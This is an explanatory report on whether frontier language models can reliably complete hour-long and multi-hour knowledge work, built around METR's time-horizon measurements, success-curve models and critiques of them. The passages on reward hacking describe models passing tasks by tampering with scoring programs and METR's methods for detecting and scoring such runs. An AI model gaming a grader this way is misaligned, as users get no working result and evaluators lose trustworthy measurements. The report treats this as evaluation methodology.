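# Will frontier language models reliably do one-hour and five-hour knowledge work?

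## What it means to do an hour or five hours of work reliably

Large language models are programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that write text and code in response to written instructions. The most capable ones at any given time, called frontier models, come from a few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many people already give these models written work that would take a person about fifteen minutes, such as a summary or a short report. It is less clear whether current or future models can do an hour of detailed analysis, or five hours of original research, well enough for someone to rely on the result. Researchers have tested this in several ways, but not all of them measure hours or success the same way, so both terms need defining first.

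A transport planner at a city council might have three tasks that take about fifteen minutes, an hour and five hours. The fifteen-minute task is a one-page summary of a consultant's report on bus use. Everything she needs is in the report, and a colleague who has read it can spot a bad summary almost at once. The one-hour task is to find every clause in a forty-page contract that lets a bus operator raise its prices or withdraw a route, and to compare each with the council's standard terms. Missing one clause can spoil the analysis. The five-hour task is a small study of whether free travel for teenagers increased passenger numbers in the towns that tried it. She has to choose towns for comparison, find the figures, decide how to handle missing years and defend a conclusion that nobody has reached before, so there is no known answer to check it against. If she chooses the towns poorly in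 the first hour, the next four hours of work are ruined.

### Human time

The lengths in these examples are human time, meaning how long the task would take a competent person, not how long the model runs. A model that finished the bus study in ten minutes would still have done a five-hour task, provided the study was sound.

The most widely cited measurements in these units come from METR, a research non-profit. METR tests agents, which are models working through a harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and memory. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They take fewer steps, since they often write in one go what a programmer would write in stages, and they have less to look up. Many also write code faster.

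A long task also has to be a single task. Summarising twenty reports at fifteen minutes each takes one person five hours, but an office could split them among twenty people or twenty copies of a model. Under METR's rule, this is a fifteen-minute task done twenty times. METR's typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

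Human time is an attractive measure because it puts very different tasks on one scale. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) calls it a "common currency". Richard Ngo set out an early version of the idea in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Ngo thought it unhelpful to treat AGI as a single threshold and proposed comparing systems with people working under a time limit. He used "t-AGI" to mean a system that, with no time limit of its own, outperforms the majority of experts at the majority of thinking tasks when each expert has a fixed time t for the work. A one-minute AGI would have to beat experts at answering questions about a short passage, looking up facts, justifying an opinion and simple computer jobs such as blurring an image. A one-hour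 AGI would have to beat them at exams, short articles, legal opinions, medical diagnosis and most other tasks in white-collar jobs. The bus study falls between this level and his one-day level, which includes running scientific experiments and reviewing scientific papers.

One commenter objected that an expert's immediate answer can draw on years of preparation. The physicist Ed Witten, for example, could answer questions about string theory at once, using intuitions built up over a career. Ngo replied that questions chosen to fit what one expert has been studying make an unfair comparison, and that the fair task is the whole period of study. The commenter also doubted that tasks that take people equal time are equally difficult for a model. Summarising a ten-thousand-page book and developing a new kind of laser sensor might each take a person a month, but the commenter expected models to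 become able to write the summary far earlier. Ngo accepted that models would not master all tasks of the same length at once, but expected the gaps to be smaller than people would otherwise suppose.

The question of preparation comes up in ordinary offices too. Someone who knows a job has context, meaning the background knowledge, files and past decisions that a newcomer lacks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, crediting Ngo with the idea behind it. They also compared outside contractors with the people who maintained the code on a handful of real issues in METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes.

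A two-hour task in METR's tests is one that a new hire or a freelance contractor could finish in two hours. If the contractors' ratio held for other work, which nobody has shown, five hours of a newcomer's time would be between 17 minutes and an hour for someone who knows the job. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a large survey from the research group MIT FutureTech, instead asked people with at least six months' experience in an occupation how long its tasks take. An hour in that survey is therefore a different amount of work from an hour in METR's tests.

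The timings are also rough. Where it can, METR times several people on a task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow worker than an ordinary average would. METR (2026) estimates that 80% of single timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length, so a task labelled as one hour may take twenty minutes or three hours. Where nobody has finished a task under timed conditions, researchers estimate its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

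### The success curve and the time horizon

Researchers can measure how often a model succeeds on tasks that take humans different amounts of time. Plotting the success rate against human time gives a success curve, which generally falls as tasks get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) defines the curve as the chance that a model succeeds on a task drawn at random from those of a given human time. The time horizon at a chosen success rate is the human time at which the curve passes through that rate. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of five hours succeeds on half of five-hour tasks. A time horizon is defined for a particular collection of tasks, so a model's horizon on software tasks can differ from its horizon on contracts.

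METR assumes that the curve has a logistic shape:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β × log(h / t)

In this equation, p is the chance of success, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how fast success falls with task length. The left-hand side is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero, so the odds are even and p is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model with a five-hour horizon has five-to-one odds of completing the one-hour contract analysis, an 83% chance of success. For the fifteen-minute summary, its odds are twenty to one, or a 95% chance.

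Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

The results depend heavily on the slope. The table applies the formula to a model with a 50% horizon of five hours, using slopes chosen for illustration.

| Slope β | 80% horizon | 95% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 9 min | 30 min |
| 1 | 1 h 15 min | 16 min | 3 min |
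| 0.5 | 19 min | 50 s | 2 s |

With a slope of 1, a model that completes half of five-hour tasks is 95% reliable only on tasks that take about 15 minutes. To reach 95% on five-hour tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of 95 hours, more than two working weeks.

Researchers express the pace of progress as a doubling time, which is how long the best model's horizon takes to double. Going from one hour to five takes about 2.3 doublings, and going from five hours to 95 takes another 4.2. This assumes that every doubling is equally hard, which may be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans about 30 minutes are hardly any harder for models than tasks that take about 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises at a fairly steady rate. By their account, extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than extending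 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fast progress on tasks of around fifteen minutes is therefore weaker evidence about five-hour work than it would be if every doubling were equally hard.

### Why "reliably" needs a number

METR's headline figure is the 50% horizon. METR (2026) warns, in a January note on the measure's limits, that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks to a model. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to detect.

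The success rate that a task requires depends largely on how hard the result is to check. Suppose that the planner checks a model's contract analysis and redoes it whenever it is wrong. If a check takes ten minutes and the model is right half the time, she spends on average ten minutes checking and thirty redoing, which saves twenty minutes of the hour she would have spent doing the analysis herself. If she can check it only by reading the whole contract again, she saves no time however often the model is right, and the model is useful only if she can trust it unchecked. Writing code that has tests is a checkable task, one whose result people can test quickly and objectively. In the comparison by Kwa and colleagues, maintainers needed only 3.5 minutes on average to grade an attempted fix. The bus study is a judgement task, one whose quality only an experienced person can assess, so a success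 rate that is good enough for code may be far too low for it.

Reliability also depends on what counts as a success. METR's tasks come with an automatic scorer that passes or fails each attempt. Mertens and colleagues had workers rate each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a manager would receive it. Scores of 1 to 3 mean the work is not useful, and scores of 4 to 6 mean it is useful with edits. A manager could use work that scores 7 or more as delivered, where 7 is minimally sufficient, 8 is the quality of an average worker and 9 is better than that. A model that always scored 6 would help a great deal, but a person would have to edit everything it produced. For delegation, reliability is the chance that a model's first attempt is usable without edits, which means a score of 7 or more on this scale.

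Other tests use a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks. The rubric score is the share of criteria the work meets, and a full pass requires meeting all of them. A model's average score can be much higher than its rate of full passes. If a contract analysis has twenty criteria and a model meets each one 95% of the time, independently of the others, its average rubric score is 95%, but it fully passes only 36% of the time.

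An average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. METR reports that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, succeeded on every run for about a third of the tasks close to its 50% horizon of a little over two hours, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If a model had an even chance on every attempt at every task, it would succeed six times out of six on only one task in 64. Nguyen and Fithian accordingly treat repeated runs of one task as correlated, even after allowing for the task's difficulty. Trying again would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results. A user who could tell in advance which tasks GPT-5 always solved could have delegated those with some confidence, even though the overall success rate was about half.

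The high levels of reliability that demanding work requires are the hardest to measure. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero. METR therefore publishes horizons at 50% and 80%. Both come from a single two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not fully independent of the 50% figure. Improvement on very hard tasks can flatten the curve and so lower a model's 80% horizon. Statements about 95% reliability on hour-long work usually rest more on the assumed shape of the curve than on direct observation.

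### Model generations

A model generation is a new flagship model from a leading developer. Several now appear each year. METR logs when it adds models to its measurements, and though these are not release dates, they show roughly how often new models appear. Between August 2025 and April 2026, METR added OpenAI's GPT-5 and versions of GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 and 5.4, which is a new version roughly every two months. It added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 in August, 4.5 in December and 4.6 in February. It lists GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 as recent models that it has not yet measured.

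Version numbers are a poor measure of how much a model has improved, and some of these releases were small improvements. At this pace, "the next two generations" covers perhaps half a year, far less than when flagship models came out a year or more apart. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test each model and skips some releases, so often nobody outside the developer has yet measured the newest model on the market.

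## METR's timed software and research-engineering tasks

METR's time horizons come from a fixed collection of technical tasks that both people and models attempt. The first version, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), appeared in March 2025 with 170 tasks. TH1.1 followed in January 2026 with 228, and METR published results from a third version, TH2, on 20 November 2026. The tasks in TH1 and TH1.1 come partly from RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems in machine learning, and partly from HCAST, a broader collection covering software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The rest are very short software tasks that Kwa and colleagues wrote for the original paper.

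Kwa and colleagues describe one task with a human time of 56 minutes. The worker gets example files in two data formats, infers the rules for turning one format into the other, and writes a Python script to do the conversion. In another task, with a human time of eight hours, the worker gets a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data and must make it about thirty times faster by moving work onto a graphics processor, without changing what the program does. Software can score the first task by comparing the converted files with correct ones, and the second by timing the faster program and comparing its output with the original's.

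### Timing people and running models

To find how long a task takes people, METR pays contractors to attempt it as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the models. METR calls these timed attempts baselines. The contractors are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity who average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A task typically gets about four attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the TH1.1 tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

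METR first tries a new model on a small practice set, where staff choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run the model six times on each task in a separate, larger test set, with limits on time and on how much text it may process. This takes roughly a thousand runs or more. Reviewers then look for runs that hit these limits and for reward hacking, in which a model gets a passing score without doing the task, for instance by tampering with the scoring program.

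METR then fits the success curve described earlier separately for each model. The 228 tasks fall into 79 families of similar tasks. A model that can do one task in a family can often do the others, so METR gives each task in a large family less weight. To estimate the uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of families, tasks and runs from its data and refits the curve each time. The resulting intervals show how much a horizon might change with a different set of similar tasks, but they do not account for possible errors in the human times.

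The choice of harness has a smaller effect. In January 2026 METR switched from its own testing software, Vivaria, to the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect. On the TH1 tasks, the switch lowered the 50% horizon of OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78 minutes and raised that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164 minutes. Of the five models METR compared, only o3 and the older GPT-4o had average scores that differed between the two systems by more than chance would explain, and both scored higher under Vivaria.

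### Horizons from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview

The table gives horizons for successive models. The TH1.1 figures are METR's first published values unless marked as corrected. The 80% horizons of o3, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which reproduces them from METR's results. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). The 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and appears to be a rounded reading of METR's chart.

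| Model | 50% horizon, TH1 | 50% horizon, TH1.1 (95% interval) | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h (32 min to 1 h 46 min) | 15 min (TH1) |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min (1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min) | 20 min (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1 h 26 min | 1 h 41 min (58 min to 2 h 50 min) | 20 min (TH1) |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min (1 h 57 min to 8 h) | 25 min (TH1) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min (2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min) | 27 min (TH1) |
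| Claude Opus 4.6 | not measured | 14 h 30 min; corrected, about 12 h (5 h to 66 h) | 1 h 3 min (TH1.1, uncorrected) |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | not measured | corrected, at least 16 h | about 4 h (TH1.1, corrected) |

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a term added to a fit to keep its parameters from taking extreme values. The correction lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by about a sixth, which is small compared with the model's interval of 5 to 66 hours.

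Changing the tasks had a larger effect than the correction. For TH1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because instructions were confusing, scoring programs had errors or models could cheat too easily. As a result, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in their spread of difficulty, which it says happens when it updates a pool of tasks without a rigid selection rule.

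The trend also became steeper, because the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had not retested the oldest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 on TH1.1, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. These differences matter a great deal for extending the trend over several years, but the levels in the table matter more for judging what current models can do.

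In 2025, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon on TH1 grew about fivefold, while the 80% horizon did not quite double. Most of the growth in the 80% horizon came in the first months of 2026, when it rose from under half an hour for Claude Opus 4.5 to about four hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The change from TH1 to TH1.1 may explain some of that increase.

The differences in slope behind these figures may also be partly noise. When METR fits a separate slope to each model, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon varies from about 4 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about 14 for Claude Opus 4.6. Nguyen and Fithian tested how well this method and one that gives all models the same slope predicted results held out from the fit. The shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the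 slow progress at 80% in 2025 and the fast progress in 2026 would look more even.

### Running out of hard tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. By early 2026, few of the second kind remained. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in TH1, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. A few lucky or unlucky results on the remaining tasks could therefore move Opus 4.6's horizon by many hours. Lee quotes David Rein of METR, who wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

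When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it included a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. Some commentators took this to mean that nobody could find the limits of the best models anymore. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that METR lacked hard enough tasks only for a 50% success standard, and that the model would still fall short on plenty of tasks if the standard were 80% or 95%.

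Marcus is right about this, which makes the TH1.1 results more useful for judging five-hour work than the notice suggests. An 80% horizon of about four hours is well within the range the tasks cover. But it comes from a curve fitted to all the tasks, so uncertainty about the longest ones affects it too.

### The November 2026 update

METR responded to this shortage with TH2. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested publicly available models on abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure".

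The new collection includes tasks estimated to take people much longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which retells an article in *MIT Technology Review*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site *The Information*, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

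A working week is about 40 hours, more than three times the corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The one-week figure is round and has passed through two publications, so it is best treated as approximate. It is also almost certainly a 50% horizon, since that is METR's headline measure. If so, a model that "can now finish a week's worth of human work", as Faisal's headline puts it, would fail about half of such tasks.

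The press accounts also simplify the trend. Both articles describe the original chart as showing a doubling every four months, but the original paper of March 2025 gave seven months for the period since 2019. METR found a rate of about four months only when it looked at more recent models. The 3.6-month figure, about 110 days, is almost exactly the rate since 2024 on TH1 and slower than the 89 days on TH1.1, so it doesn't show a new acceleration. The comparison is loose because doubling times depend on the models and dates included, but it suggests that the trend continued at roughly its recent pace.

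A rough check with the two models gives a similar doubling time. Going from 12 hours to 40 takes about 1.7 doublings. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September, so each doubling took about four months. The close match could be partly luck, because the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 alone spans more than three doublings.

### Judgement tasks in the same report

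METR's researchers also gave models tasks that software can't score. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, the kind of test METR itself builds. METR researchers scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, found none of them useful. In another task, models had to score philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The evaluation task resembles the planner's bus study, since the worker has to decide what is worth finding out and how to find it. METR's researchers are well placed to grade it because they would use the result. They also know which ideas METR has already tried and rejected, information that a model working from written instructions lacks. A capable new employee might fail for the same reason, so the model's score would be easier to interpret alongside the scores of newcomers given the same brief.

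A count of zero is stronger evidence the more designs the staff scored. If they scored five independent designs, a model that produced a useful one 45% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none. With fifty designs, a count of zero would rule out rates above about 6% by the same 5% standard. In either case, the models were well short of the reliability needed to do the work unsupervised.

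Grading philosophical arguments is a different ability from coming up with ideas, and it bears more directly on whether models could check judgement tasks for people. If models could reliably tell a good argument from a bad one, a user could have one model write several analyses and another pick the best. A model that grades worse than people would be a weak substitute for an experienced reader.

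Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by Newsroom America, welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests. He was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and thought a fuller understanding would need much more work. One explanation in the article is that developers can train models on coding and mathematics by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when choosing a research direction.

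### How realistic the tasks are

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's chart is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace many office workers. His first complaint is that the tasks are contrived. He credits METR with admitting this and quotes from the original paper's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. Automatic scoring limits how open-ended a task can be and leaves little need for value judgements. The worker never has to coordinate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require careful use of a scarce resource or heavily penalize a single mistake.

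Lee adds that real tasks are often connected to other tasks, that their goals can change, and that people may disagree about whether the work was done well. All of this applies to the planner's bus study. For example, if the council changes its mind halfway through about which age group should travel free, the planner has to notice how that affects the analysis.

METR accepts most of the criticism. It calls its tasks much "cleaner" than real paid work, and reports that agents did worse on the messier tasks in the original collection. It later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when scoring is automatic. But it defends the trend, because it found similar exponential growth in other domains, though from different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

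This defence supports using the chart to judge whether models are improving, but not applying its time horizons to other kinds of work. If horizons differ by a factor of a hundred between domains, a model with a 40-hour horizon on METR's software tasks could have a 24-minute horizon in another domain. Many programmers do work that resembles METR's tasks, with a clear specification and tests to pass, and the results are fairly direct evidence about that work. Witkin therefore goes too far when he doubts that we can learn anything of substance from the benchmark.

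### How far the human times can be trusted

Witkin's second complaint is that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of its peers. Four attempts per task is few, and graduates of leading universities are not typical programmers, but this could make METR's horizons either too low or too high. If the contractors are faster than the average professional, METR's human times are too short and the horizons too low. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long, because its contractors lack context.

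METR's human timings are least reliable for the longest tasks, which determine whether a model's horizon is 12 hours or 40. Of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 with a human time of eight hours or more, METR measured baselines for only 5 and estimated the rest. Newsroom America describes the method as having models attempt tasks that people had also completed, but people had not completed most of the 26 estimated tasks.

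*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data to see how much this matters. METR treats each human time as exactly known. Carrying the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. An error in the same direction on every task would do more harm. If the people METR hired all happened to be unusually fast, or all unusually slow, by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

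METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Someone who gives up after six hours would have needed more than six hours to succeed, so ignoring that attempt makes the task look shorter than it is and understates what models can do. When ErnestScribbler took failures into account, models' time horizons rose by 28 to 47%.

The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, as one would expect if the errors affect all tasks alike. If every human time is double the true value, every model's horizon is doubled too, and the time between doublings stays the same. ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the trend but cannot be detected in the public data. METR may have assigned its strongest contractors to its hardest tasks. The labels would then understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones,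 and progress would have been faster than the chart shows.

Some evidence also supports using human time as the scale. METR announced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and reported there that the time experts needed strongly predicted whether models would succeed. Using a different statistical method, Nguyen and Fithian found that human time predicts a task's difficulty for models well overall, except below half an hour, where the relationship is flat. They also point out that the fit doesn't use release dates, so METR's method does not build the exponential growth into the results. They recommend repeating such checks as METR adds longer tasks, since a relationship found in two-hour tasks might not extend to two-week ones.

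### Counting attempts that cheat

A horizon also depends on how METR counts runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at five-hour tasks. It solves six honestly, fails two, and passes two by tampering with the scoring program. Its success rate is 80% if the cheating runs count as successes, 60% if they count as failures, and 75% if they are left out. An 80% horizon is especially sensitive to this choice because a few runs can move a model's success rate across the 80% threshold.

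METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for cheating. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide whether to change the scores. This guards against counting obvious cheats as successes, but a clever hack in a long run may be hard to spot.

Counting a detected cheat as a failure is clearly right for readers who want to delegate work, since a user whose model cheats does not get the program they asked for. It is less clearly right for readers who want to know what a model is capable of, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and the failure could then understate its ability. METR reports one number for both purposes.

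### One hour and five hours at 80%

On METR's tasks, the best models reached one hour at 80% success in the first half of 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 barely reached it, with an 80% horizon of 1 hour 3 minutes before the March correction. If METR's human times are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, its true 80% horizon could be from 27 minutes to almost two and a half hours. Claude Mythos Preview's four hours would still be about an hour and three quarters after dividing by 2.3.

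For the best models of late 2026, 80% success on five-hour tasks is plausible but not certain, and less likely than on one-hour tasks. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was somewhat shorter than five hours. GPT-6 Astra's success rate can be roughly estimated by taking its 50% horizon as 40 hours and assuming that its success rate falls with task length about as steeply as those of earlier models. If its 50% horizon is 14 times its 80% horizon, as for Claude Opus 4.6, its 80% horizon is a little under three hours, and it would complete about 75% of five-hour tasks. If the ratio is 4, as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its 80% horizon is ten hours, and it would complete about 89% of them.

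These times measure how long a newcomer takes to do self-contained work that a program can score. A software team with good tests could get a lot out of a model at this level because the tests would catch most of the failed attempts, but the planner has no such tests for her bus study.

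## Why success falls as tasks get longer

The simplest explanation for why models do worse on longer tasks is that more work gives them more chances to make a mistake that ruins the result. If this were the whole explanation, we could calculate a model's success rate at five hours from its rate at one hour. Other explanations lead to different forecasts and different remedies.

### The half-life model

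Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, worked out the consequences of the simple explanation in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He supposed that a model has the same small chance of making a fatal error in every minute of human time. If s is its chance of getting through one minute safely, then a task of t minutes requires t safe minutes in a row:

success = s^t

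Let h be the model's 50% horizon in minutes, so that s^h = 1/2 and therefore s = 2^(−1/h). Substituting this into the first equation gives

success = 2^(−t/h)

Radioactive decay follows the same formula, with h as the half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. An hour's work carries the same total risk of failure whether it is treated as a single task or as six ten-minute parts.

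Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate q:

t = h × log₂(1/q)

The 80% horizon must be about a third of the 50% horizon, because log₂(1.25) is about 0.32. By the same formula, the 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about a seventieth. When Ord wrote, the 50% horizon was doubling every seven months, so he expected the 80% horizon to reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did, and the 99% horizon about four years after. If horizons double every four months, those delays shrink to about six and a half months and two years.

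The formula fitted the data available in early 2025. The 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is close to the formula's prediction of a third given the noise. Ord found that his curve fitted roughly as well as METR's logistic curve, although his has one adjustable parameter instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all go right, and that models were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

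### Flatter curves in newer models

The formula does worse on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. In March, METR put the model's 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes its values from METR's data file, gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, with an interval of 27 to 170 minutes. With a 12-hour half-life, the formula predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 52 minutes, well above that interval. The 50% horizon is about ten times the 80% horizon, but the formula predicts a ratio of about three. (The ratio was about 14 before METR's correction in March.) The same data file gives ratios of about six for Claude Opus 4.5 and a little over five for GPT-5.2. For Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio is at least four.

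A larger ratio between a model's two horizons means a flatter success curve. For Claude Opus 4.6, the two horizons give a slope of β = log 4 / log(720/70), or about 0.59, in METR's logistic formula. The table compares the resulting curve with one based on a 12-hour half-life.

| | Half-life model | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| Success at 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| Success at 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
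| Success at 5 hours | 75% | 63% |
| 95% horizon | 53 min | 5 min |

On the logistic curve, the model does worse than the half-life formula predicts at all three lengths, especially at high standards of reliability. But its success rate falls more slowly as tasks get longer. If a five-hour task consisted of five one-hour stages, each with an independent 81% chance of success, the model would complete 35% of five-hour tasks, compared with 63% on the logistic curve.

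The five-minute figure for 95% reliability is an extrapolation, and a different curve through the same two horizons would give a different answer.

Some of the flatness may come from the way METR fits the curve. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so when a model fails a few of them, the fit becomes flatter. METR tested this by changing every result on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. Although this change only improved the results of Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Its 80% horizon almost doubled to just over two hours, so the ratio between the two fell from ten to a little over four.

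Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, because some tasks labelled as long are short and some labelled as short are long. METR estimated the effect by adding more noise to the times and extrapolating back to no noise. The adjusted 50% and 80% horizons were 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of six. With those values the logistic formula gives 83% success at one hour and 58% at five, close to the rates in the table, but the 95% horizon doubles to ten minutes. The estimates for one and five hours are therefore much less sensitive to errors in the human times than any estimate of 95% reliability. METR stresses that its adjustment is very uncertain.

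### Whether the risk changes during a task

Ord's formula assumes that the risk of failure is the same in every minute. Hamilton (2026) relaxed this assumption using the Weibull distribution, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. In terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

success = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is the half-life formula. When κ is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on, and when κ is above 1 it rises. Hamilton fitted the curve to METR's data and found that κ was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones. For the people METR had timed, κ was about 0.37. Hamilton suggested that a person who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later, while models keep a higher background rate of failure throughout. Larger models had lower failure rates overall, but κ did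 not clearly change with model size.

This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), to abandon the assumption of constant risk. He was struck that κ was significantly below 1 for every model. But the data could not show whether the Weibull curve was better than METR's logistic curve. Hamilton found that each fitted better for seven of the models. The two curves give similar success rates near the middle but very different ones at the extremes. In one of Ord's examples, the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth of that on the logistic curve, and he concludes that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

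A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce a curve of this shape, however, even if the model's risk of failure per minute never falls during a task. Suppose that a model has a half-life of 40 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, with a constant risk per minute within each group. It completes 74% of one-hour tasks, 47% of five-hour tasks and 42% of ten-hour tasks. The success rate drops by 26 points over the first hour but by only 5 points between hours five and ten, because by hour five almost all the successes are on easy tasks. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his original paper.

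In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that any logistic success curve with a slope of 1 or less could come either from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant risk or from tasks in which the risk rises. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, but repeated runs of the same task can help. If the risk per minute is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of an equally hard two-hour task. The chance that both short runs succeed should then equal the chance that the long run does, whatever the mixture of easy and hard tasks. If the two short runs succeed together more often than the long run succeeds, the second hour of a two-hour task must be riskier than the first.

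Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. The results suggested that the risk of failure rises during a task for all five of the strongest models in the TH1 data and for nine of the ten strongest in TH1.1. When Zhao kept only the TH1.1 tasks that METR had timed people doing, the results suggested a rising risk for none of the ten. No model showed clear evidence of a falling risk.

The test assumes that the mixture of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a five-hour task is as risky as a whole one-hour task. Neither assumption can be checked with METR's data. If five-hour tasks are harder from the start, models could produce the same results without becoming more error-prone as they work. Zhao accepts both readings and recommends testing the same task at several lengths. For now, Hamilton's low values of κ are weak evidence that models recover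 from their mistakes, and no evidence that a model still on track after four hours will probably finish the fifth.

### Rival explanations and what they predict

*5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay drawing on its author's experience at METR, gives five reasons why long tasks might be harder for models and traces them all to training. Short tasks are easier to write, and a developer can train a model on many more of them with the same amount of compute, so models have probably had little practice at long ones.

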